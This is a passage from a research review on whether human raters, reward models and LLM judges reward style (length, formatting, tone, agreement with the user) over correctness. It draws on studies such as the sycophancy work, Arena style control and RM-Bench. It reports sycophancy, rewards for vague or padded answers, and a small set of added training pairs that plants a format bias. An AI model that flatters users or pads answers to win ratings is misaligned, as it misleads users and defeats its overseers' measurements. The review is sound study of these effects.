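In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared factual errors directly with other flaws. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and severity of factual errors, and the quality of the English, and they corrected the results by hand. The major errors were obvious, such as an answer about stress that recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

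A total of 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty expert annotators, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A difference of d points between two versions implies that the higher-rated one wins with probability

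1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a tie counted as half a win. Their ratings imply the following win rates against an answer of about 100 words with several major factual errors.

| Version without factual errors | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words, good English | 59% | 83% |
| About 100 words, grammatical mistakes | 49% | 78% |
| About 50 words, good English | 42% | 69% |

When everything else was equal, crowdworkers preferred correct answers to ones with errors, but only by a small margin. Halving the length of the correct answer was enough to make them prefer the one with errors. When both answers were correct, the longer one beat the shorter one 67 percent of the time, so length mattered more to crowdworkers than several major errors did. The experts ranked the error-free version first in all three comparisons.

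Some of the preference for longer answers may be reasonable, because 50 words leave less room for useful detail. The expert ratings are also imprecise, since each version appeared in only a few dozen of the 200 comparisons. The gap between the groups still suggests that the choice of raters can determine whether more substantive answers get better labels. These experts had no special knowledge of the topics, so much of the difference may come from more careful reading.

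Both studies used answers from models available in 2023. Current models make fewer errors, but their errors may be harder to notice than, for example, advice to drink ten cups of coffee.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters favor responses that match what the user already believes. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from these features.

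The regression correctly predicted the preferred response in 71.3 percent of new pairs, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

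These results suggest that the prompt matters in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues' features, which describe only the responses, captured 30 percent of their reward model's advantage over guessing in that dataset. Sharma and colleagues' features nearly matched a reward model, and some of them, such as agreement with the user, can't be judged without the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different samples, measures and reward models.

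A general preference among raters can fall outside the task-general part of a score. Raters may favour agreement on every topic, for example, but a response that supports one user's view contradicts another's. In the notation r(x, y) = g(y) + s(x, y), a reward for agreement therefore belongs mainly to s. A reward model can use the prompt closely and still learn to score agreement above correctness.

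Sharma and colleagues then tested whether raters prefer truth to agreement. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers compared a response that corrected the user with one that convincingly agreed. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

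The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness, preferring the agreeable response to a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but it still chose the agreeable response for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. The test favoured the agreeable responses because the team used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The test therefore measures how well raters resist unusually persuasive falsehoods, which are probably rare in ordinary preference data.

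Agreement is also often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this when they re-examined the question in three datasets. A language model identified the user's claims in 41,783 conversations, judged whether they were valid, and rated how far each response agreed with them. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92 percent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

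| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters slightly preferred responses that agreed with the user, though in every dataset the two responses most often agreed equally. When a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, HH-RLHF raters largely stopped rewarding agreement and Community Alignment raters slightly penalised it, but Arena voters rewarded it more than they did when a claim was contested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions while HH-RLHF raters only imagine being the user. The figures do not adjust for response length or other qualities, so agreeable responses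 may sometimes have won for unrelated reasons.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained on well-founded labels can still learn to agree as a general rule if most users in the dataset make valid claims.

### Preference and rated correctness

The evidence that raters reward substance comes mainly from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, where raters scored several qualities of each response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected the first version, *HelpSteer*, which has about 37,000 responses scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They wanted labels that specify what makes a response helpful, because a model trained only on choices between responses might learn to prefer long answers for their length.

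*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with stronger language models and at least three raters per response instead of one. The table gives each quality's correlation with rated helpfulness.

| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

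In HelpSteer2, rated correctness accounts for 89 percent of the variance in rated helpfulness (r = 0.943), while length accounts for less than 1 percent. Wang and colleagues think correctness matters more than it did in the original HelpSteer because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. Averaging several raters' scores also reduces noise, which may explain part of the increase.

Helpfulness scores in turn closely match preferences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which adds direct comparisons of the responses scored in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness scores. Raters were told to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and to search the internet when unsure of a fact.

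These conditions are more favourable than those in many datasets, because NVIDIA filtered out prompts containing code, which the raters lacked the expertise to judge, and discarded about half of all annotations during quality control. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness also covers responses to different prompts, so some of it may arise because hard prompts produce answers that are both less correct and less helpful. A reward model trained on comparisons has to account for differences between two answers to the same prompt.

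### The halo effect

The same people scored correctness and helpfulness, so the scores may reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences every specific rating. A rater who likes an answer may give it a high correctness score without checking the facts, in which case the preference would explain the correctness score rather than the reverse.

A rough calculation suggests that the raters' errors on the two scales are related. After filtering, agreement between raters was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If that figure measures the reliability of one rater, averaging three raters gives a reliability of

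(3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

The reported correlation between average helpfulness and average correctness ratings is 0.943. If rating errors on the two scales were independent, the correlation should not exceed about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. This small excess suggests that a rater who scores an answer too high for correctness tends to score it too high for helpfulness as well.

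A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would raters who mistakenly believe an answer is false and reasonably mark it down on both scales. Coherence has a correlation of only 0.50 with helpfulness, which is evidence against a halo strong enough to affect every rating. That correlation is low partly because most answers scored near the top for coherence and raters agreed less about it.

Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence of a halo by showing raters some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch did not make the responses' statements any less true, and the instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The raters still marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, but did not mark them down for repetition or formatting, which are easier to check.

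Wu and Aji found a similar pattern when they asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers' accuracy judgments gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963, short answers with several major errors 955, and longer correct answers 1056. Length therefore changed the accuracy ratings far more than factual errors did. The experts also rated long correct answers as more accurate than short correct ones, at 1180 and 1040. Some raters may have treated missing detail as inaccuracy, but Wu and Aji had defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency.

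A high correlation between preference and rated correctness shows that people prefer answers they believe to be correct. An answer's confident tone and length can influence that belief, especially among crowdworkers with little time to check.

The order of the questions may also matter. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error when the same person had first checked the text for errors. They attribute this to priming, where looking for errors makes people give them more weight afterwards. HelpSteer2's raters likewise scored correctness before choosing between the responses. If priming explains the high correlation, scoring correctness first may have made the choices themselves more sensitive to it. A halo effect would leave the choices unchanged and only make the correctness scores agree with them.

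## Regressions on public votes: length, formatting and tone

Voters on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) don't score answers for correctness, so researchers have to use the answers themselves to infer what voters reward. They usually add measures of style to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by the research group then running the site, introduced this method as "style control". An ordinary ranking applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole chatbots and gives each one a strength, β. Style control adds four terms for the style of the two answers:

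P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values compare the answers' length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS first calculated each one as a proportional difference, (a − b) / (a + b), so a 20-token gap gives −0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but −0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescaled each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across votes. The regression estimates β and γ together, and the controlled leaderboard ranks models by β, their estimated strength when both answers have the same style.

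| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56 percent of votes, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51 percent. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the formatting coefficients were two to four times as large, but leaving out formatting barely changed the length coefficient. Much of the apparent preference for formatting on Arena therefore overlaps with a preference for longer answers.

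Each feature has a single weight across all votes, as in Movva and colleagues' regression, so the coefficients in this table cannot show whether the preference for a feature differs between tasks.

### Which models moved

The table shows model ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for all four features. Models can share a rank. The hard-prompt category covers about a third of Arena's questions.

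| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, each fell at least five places in both rankings. This fits the view that their style had won them more votes than their substance would have, and it helps explain why GPT-4o mini had ranked level with much larger models.

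Length has the largest coefficient, but controlling for formatting changed some models' ranks more. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. GPT-4o mini fell to 8th with the length control and to 11th with the formatting control. The adjustment to a model's score depends on the coefficient multiplied by how much the model's style differs from its opponents', so even a small coefficient can matter for a model that formats much more or less than others.

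### Tone and the Llama 4 Maverick case

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381, compared with 0.0290 for headers. The emoji coefficient was close to zero, at −0.0039. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and a neutral one −0.0258.

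Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, before adjusting for which models wrote them or how long they were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where a harsh answer does what the user asked. Their regression has a single coefficient for very negative answers, −0.0034, which averages these requests with others where the same tone would be rude.

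Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that lost ground after this adjustment, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The Maverick entry had already caused a dispute because it was not the model Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version to the site and changed its rules for developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower.

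The case shows that a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for voters. It is weaker evidence that voters chose worse answers, since the tuning could have changed the content as well as the style. The fall in the adjusted ranking shows only that style accounted for part of the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a wider problem on Arena, where some developers tested models privately and reported their scores selectively. A developer who tries many versions and publishes the most successful one can select for style unintentionally.

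### Length, formatting and waiting time on SEAL Showdown

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The votes come from users of an ordinary chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare their current model with another. Coding made up 12.4 percent of the prompts and reasoning 4.0 percent, so most of the votes concern everyday conversation.

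An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. When Scale AI controlled for the difference in length, the number of formatting elements and the time each answer took to load, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, fell from 1st to 4th, and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. With formatting as the only control, OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th, because the site had often received its answers without formatting.

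Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But many of the slow answers came from models that do extra reasoning before they respond, and these models beat their faster versions on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time can therefore penalise a model for reasoning that improved its answers. When loading time was the only control, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th.

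### Practice and coefficients in 2026

Arena made style control the default view of its leaderboard in May 2025 and now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. The site has also extended the method to other influences on votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a term added in May for votes cast partway through a conversation, where users favoured the answer on the left. An answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so correcting for position is easier to justify than correcting for length.

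Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report new coefficients in *RSI Arena*. They had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then collected votes on the assistants online and at a conference. The agents trained their assistants further before a second round of voting. Their regression uses the same proportional differences as Arena's, so the coefficients are roughly comparable. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

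| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

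The intervals are wide because the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. Even so, the coefficient for lists was clearly larger than on Arena in both rounds. The longer answer won 72 percent of decisive votes in the first round, but the length coefficient there was not clearly above zero. In the regression, lists and bold text, which tend to appear in longer answers, accounted for much of the preference for longer answers.

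Bold text also stands out in a far larger sample from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes on 116 models. When their regression included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19 percent higher odds of winning. When they added length and several measures of language, the figure was 11 percent for bold text and 8 percent for length. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17 percent higher odds. They standardised raw rather than proportional differences, so these figures are not directly comparable with Arena's, but the results suggest that length is not the dominant feature on every site.

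Style control can greatly change a model's rank on a leaderboard. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

### The same correction for an LLM judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had already used this kind of regression on an automatic benchmark. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against answers from a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues predicted the judge's choices from three terms:

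P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction)

Here d is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens for large differences, so beyond a certain point an answer gains little from being longer. The instruction term accounts for models doing better on some requests than others. The adjusted win rate is calculated from the fitted regression with the length term set to zero. It estimates how the judge would choose if the two answers were equally long.

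The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible. With the correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and Arena's also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The improvement suggests that the judge rewarded length more than people did, or that developers had learned to exploit the judge. Dubois and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. The improvement does not show that length is irrelevant to people, because Arena had not yet introduced style control and its rankings still reflected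 voters' own preference for long answers.

### Whether length stands for quality

Long answers often contain more information, so controlling for length can remove credit for that information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) divide a model's win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information, which usually grows with length. Their controlled experiments with LLM judges indicate that length affects the verdict by changing information mass. They compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of using a regression.

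Style control can attribute the effect of useful content to length. Suppose voters care only about useful points, each point takes 100 words to explain, and each raises the log-odds of winning by 0.3. A model that includes two more useful points than its rival has a log-odds advantage of 0.6, enough to win 65 percent of votes. If answers contain no padding, length is exactly proportional to the number of points, so the regression can attribute the whole advantage to length and rate the two models as equal.

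Adding a term for each model solves only part of this problem. On Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 29 percent higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues added these terms, and 11 percent higher odds afterwards. More than half of the original association therefore came from differences between models. Movva and colleagues did not include such terms, which may partly explain why their estimate for formatting on Arena is larger than LMSYS's. The remaining association can still reflect quality, because the same model may write longer and better-organised answers on subjects it knows well.

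If style control mainly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree more closely with tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, though every interval for the difference included zero. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after the formatting control and 0.635 after controls for formatting, length and language. The comparison covers only 38 models and leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest. The benchmarks also measure little of what makes a good answer to an everyday question. Still, the results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is closer to true ability.

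Length and content can change together. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote answers with a median of 61 tokens in the first round and 508 in the second. Its rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own assistant to 35 below, even with style control. The longer answers probably contained more of what users needed, but a regression fitted to smaller differences in length may also be unable to correct fully for one this large.

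### Whether style effects depend on the task

If voters had a general taste for length, its coefficient would be similar across different kinds of request. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,652 votes on chatbots that can search the web. The coefficient for length was 0.334 across all requests and 0.156 for simple factual questions. Between equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 58 percent of votes overall and 54 percent on factual questions. Voters seem to like length in both cases, but about half as much on simple factual questions.

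Irrelevant citations are a clearer candidate for a spurious cue in the same votes. In a sample of about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. The near-equal coefficients suggest that voters rarely open the links, though answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it stopped applying style control by default to the search leaderboard.

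Zilinskas and colleagues estimated formatting effects separately for nine kinds of task. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for a one standard deviation increase in each feature. An asterisk marks changes whose 95 percent interval excludes zero.

| Task | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
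| Summarisation | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2%* |

The preference for bold text is close to general, since its estimated effect was positive in eight of the nine tasks and in all 14 subject areas, from education to politics. Code blocks helped in programming and translation but hurt in writing, a difference that is lost in the pooled estimate of +0.8 percent. The figures for individual tasks are rough because keyword rules sorted the prompts into tasks, and about a third of the prompts matched no task.

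The preference for bold text was also weaker in longer conversations. With the other features in the regression, the association between bold text and winning was 15.8 percent after one question and 3.1 percent after two or more. Voters who have seen several answers from each model may rely less on appearance. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference may instead reflect different people or problems in the longer conversations.

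The link between length and winning also varied within Compar:IA, where it was stronger for short answers. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, and 6.3 percent higher odds among longer answers. This fits the idea that extra text helps most when an answer would otherwise be incomplete.

### Rankings for individual voters

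All these coefficients are averages over voters as well as tasks. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the one based on all 13,383 users in the dataset. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that a single leaderboard is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

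Sparse data could produce much of this disagreement. Users averaged 59 different questions across 20 models, so each person made roughly six comparisons per model. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The same votes also produced two very different correlations depending on the method. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlations differed from zero, but even users with identical tastes would not produce a correlation of 1 from so few votes. A better baseline would be rankings made from equally small random samples of everyone's votes.

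Differences between users may also come from their tasks. Some people in the dataset asked about a few subjects and others about many. A programmer and a novelist could prefer different models because one model is better at programming and the other at fiction, even if both people would choose the same answer to any given question. Both could also like long or formatted answers, but the personal rankings would not show this because they compare whole models and do not estimate how each user responds to style.

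## Controlled pairs that set style against substance

A regression on votes has to separate style from content after the fact, which is difficult because the two tend to change together. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by writing the responses themselves. They can measure the effect of style by comparing scores for two responses that say the same thing in different styles, and the effect of substance by adding an error to one of two responses that share a style. Giving the wrong answer the more appealing style tests directly whether style swamps substance.

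### How RM-Bench combines style and errors

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of correct and incorrect answers in four domains, mostly with GPT-4o. For chat, they prompted the model to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. In one wrong answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the team kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety domain includes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless questions that sound alarming, which it should answer.

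Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output is detailed and uses Markdown formatting. The team had GPT-4o strip the formatting to get a plain version, then summarise that to get a concise one. Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Hard: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

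The table shows the percentage of pairs that four of the tested models ranked correctly. Guessing gives 50 percent.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the highest average of nearly 40 models but did worse than guessing on hard pairs, as did 12 others in the top 20. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM usually picks the elaborate answer, while SOLAR does better when the wrong answer is the elaborate one, which suggests that it favours plain answers.

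Skywork's hard score also varies greatly by domain. It was 33.9 percent in chat, 28.4 percent in mathematics and 30.7 percent in code. Because the overall score of 46.6 percent averages the four domains, the safety score must have been about 93 percent. A refusal differs from a compliant answer throughout, whereas a wrong derivation may differ from a correct one in a single step. Similarly, Nemotron scores correctness separately from verbosity, but its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety.

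A rough calculation of the two effects assumes that the correct answer's lead in score follows a bell curve when the styles match, and that a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus. Skywork's easy, normal and hard scores in mathematics (87.6, 65.9 and 28.4 percent) then imply an average lead of 0.41 standard deviations for correct answers and a style bonus of about 0.86. In chat, the figures are 0.84 and 1.02. The style bonus is therefore larger than the correct answer's average lead in both domains, and the gap is wider in mathematics, where the model is less accurate at identifying the correct answer.

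Only part of this bonus is for style in the strict sense. Concise chat answers average 40 tokens and wrong answers with Markdown average 489, so a hard pair can consist of one correct sentence and a long explanation with one mistake. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers tended to choose a longer answer with errors over a short correct one. A reward model that accurately predicts such raters' choices can therefore fail hard pairs, though it is still rewarding a false answer.

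Later models have higher averages. For example, the HelpSteer3 model trained on Multilingual pairs averages 82.4 percent. But even an average this high can hide a weakness, because a model with perfect scores on easy and normal pairs could reach it with only 47 percent on hard pairs. The HelpSteer3 model's real score on hard pairs is probably well above that.

### The same model trained on different preferences

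Liu and colleagues also tested four reward models built on the same 13-billion-parameter language model, each trained on about 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Arena (2023) | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |

The model trained on Arena votes did barely better than chance when styles matched, and chose the more elaborate answer in about 86 percent of the other pairs. The HH-RLHF model relied on style much less, which is consistent with that dataset's uniform formatting. All four models received the prompt and had the same architecture, so the loss function alone cannot explain the difference. But the datasets also cover different subjects, so the comparison does not show which property of the data mattered.

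Models trained with DPO on the same four datasets averaged 2 to 5 points higher than these reward models. DPO measures its reward relative to the starting model, and when Liu and colleagues left that model out of the calculation, the averages fell below those of the ordinary reward models. The comparison with the starting model probably removes some of the reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability anyway.

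### Changing the format alone

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined formats one at a time, first counting how often each appeared in preferred and rejected responses. On Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6 percent of the responses people preferred and 4.5 percent of those they rejected. Lists appeared in 38.8 and 31.7 percent, respectively. The difference for bold text was larger in GPT-4's AlpacaEval choices, where it appeared in 42.8 percent of preferred responses and 16.8 percent of rejected ones. These counts do not hold content fixed, so they are weaker evidence than controlled pairs.

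In the controlled test, the team removed a format from responses that used it and left the rest unchanged. The table shows how often four models preferred the original over 200 pairs per format, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
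| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All four models preferred bold text, but their preferences differed on emojis and links. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several known biases. It had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX and a stronger one for lists.

These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. A reward model that adds only 0.01 points for bold text would score the bold version higher every time if nothing else differed, but the bonus would almost never affect a comparison between a right and a wrong answer. Choosing the formatted version may also be reasonable, since bold text and lists can make the same content easier to read.

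Zhang and colleagues then measured how much data it takes to create such a preference. They started from a dataset of 71,600 pairs labelled by GPT-4, removed every pair containing the format being tested, and added pairs in which the formatted version always won.

| Added pairs | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
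| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 added pairs were enough to give the model a clear preference for lists. The two responses in each of these pairs had the same content, so the model could lower its loss on them only by rewarding the format. No other pair contained a list, so none counteracted the preference. Ordinary datasets include many pairs where the plainer response wins, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect in them.

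### Why rewriting needs a second rewrite

Most controlled pairs depend on a language model to change one quality and leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that the model often changes other qualities too. For example, GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when asked to change something unrelated. Comparing the original with the rewrite then wrongly attributes the effect of these corrections to the requested change.

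Their solution is to rewrite the response twice. Let y be a response with the quality of interest, y₀ a rewrite that removes it, and y₀₁ a rewrite of y₀ that puts it back. The two estimates of the quality's effect are

single rewrite: r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)

double rewrite: r(x, y₀₁) − r(x, y₀)

Reber and colleagues tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel changed its reward model score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, which raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite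 estimate stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

The method gives an unbiased estimate if the unintended changes follow the same pattern in both directions and add to the score independently of the quality being measured. The first condition is questionable for length, because asking for a longer answer often adds information and asking for a shorter one removes it.

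When the team applied the method to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average score between long and short responses in the same datasets. They suggest that apparent length bias may come mainly from other qualities common in long responses. FsfairX, one of the models they tested, ranked only 18.6 percent of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs correctly. Both results can be right because RM-Bench's elaborate answers add formatting and information as well as length.

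### Comparing the models with people

A model's strong preference for a style may match what people want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by showing the same pairs to models and people. They used double rewriting to exaggerate five qualities: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per quality, and the team compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

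The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average, where random choices would disagree in about 50 percent. The rate depended heavily on the quality:

- For lists, reward models disagreed with people only about 15 percent of the time. Both groups usually preferred the structured version.
- For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed more than half the time, mostly because they liked these qualities more than people did.
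- For agreement with the user, reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did. LLM judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

The preference for lists is therefore general but not clearly an error, at least for the short English questions in this test. The preference for vagueness is more harmful because the models rewarded answers that replaced specific claims with broad ones, in reply to scientific questions where users need detail.

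Some of the disagreement comes from how the study counted votes. Raters could declare a tie, but the study counted anything short of a majority for the exaggerated version as a preference for the other one, so a model that chose the exaggerated version in a tied pair would count as wrong. Majority votes among three raters are also noisy, especially when two responses have nearly the same content.

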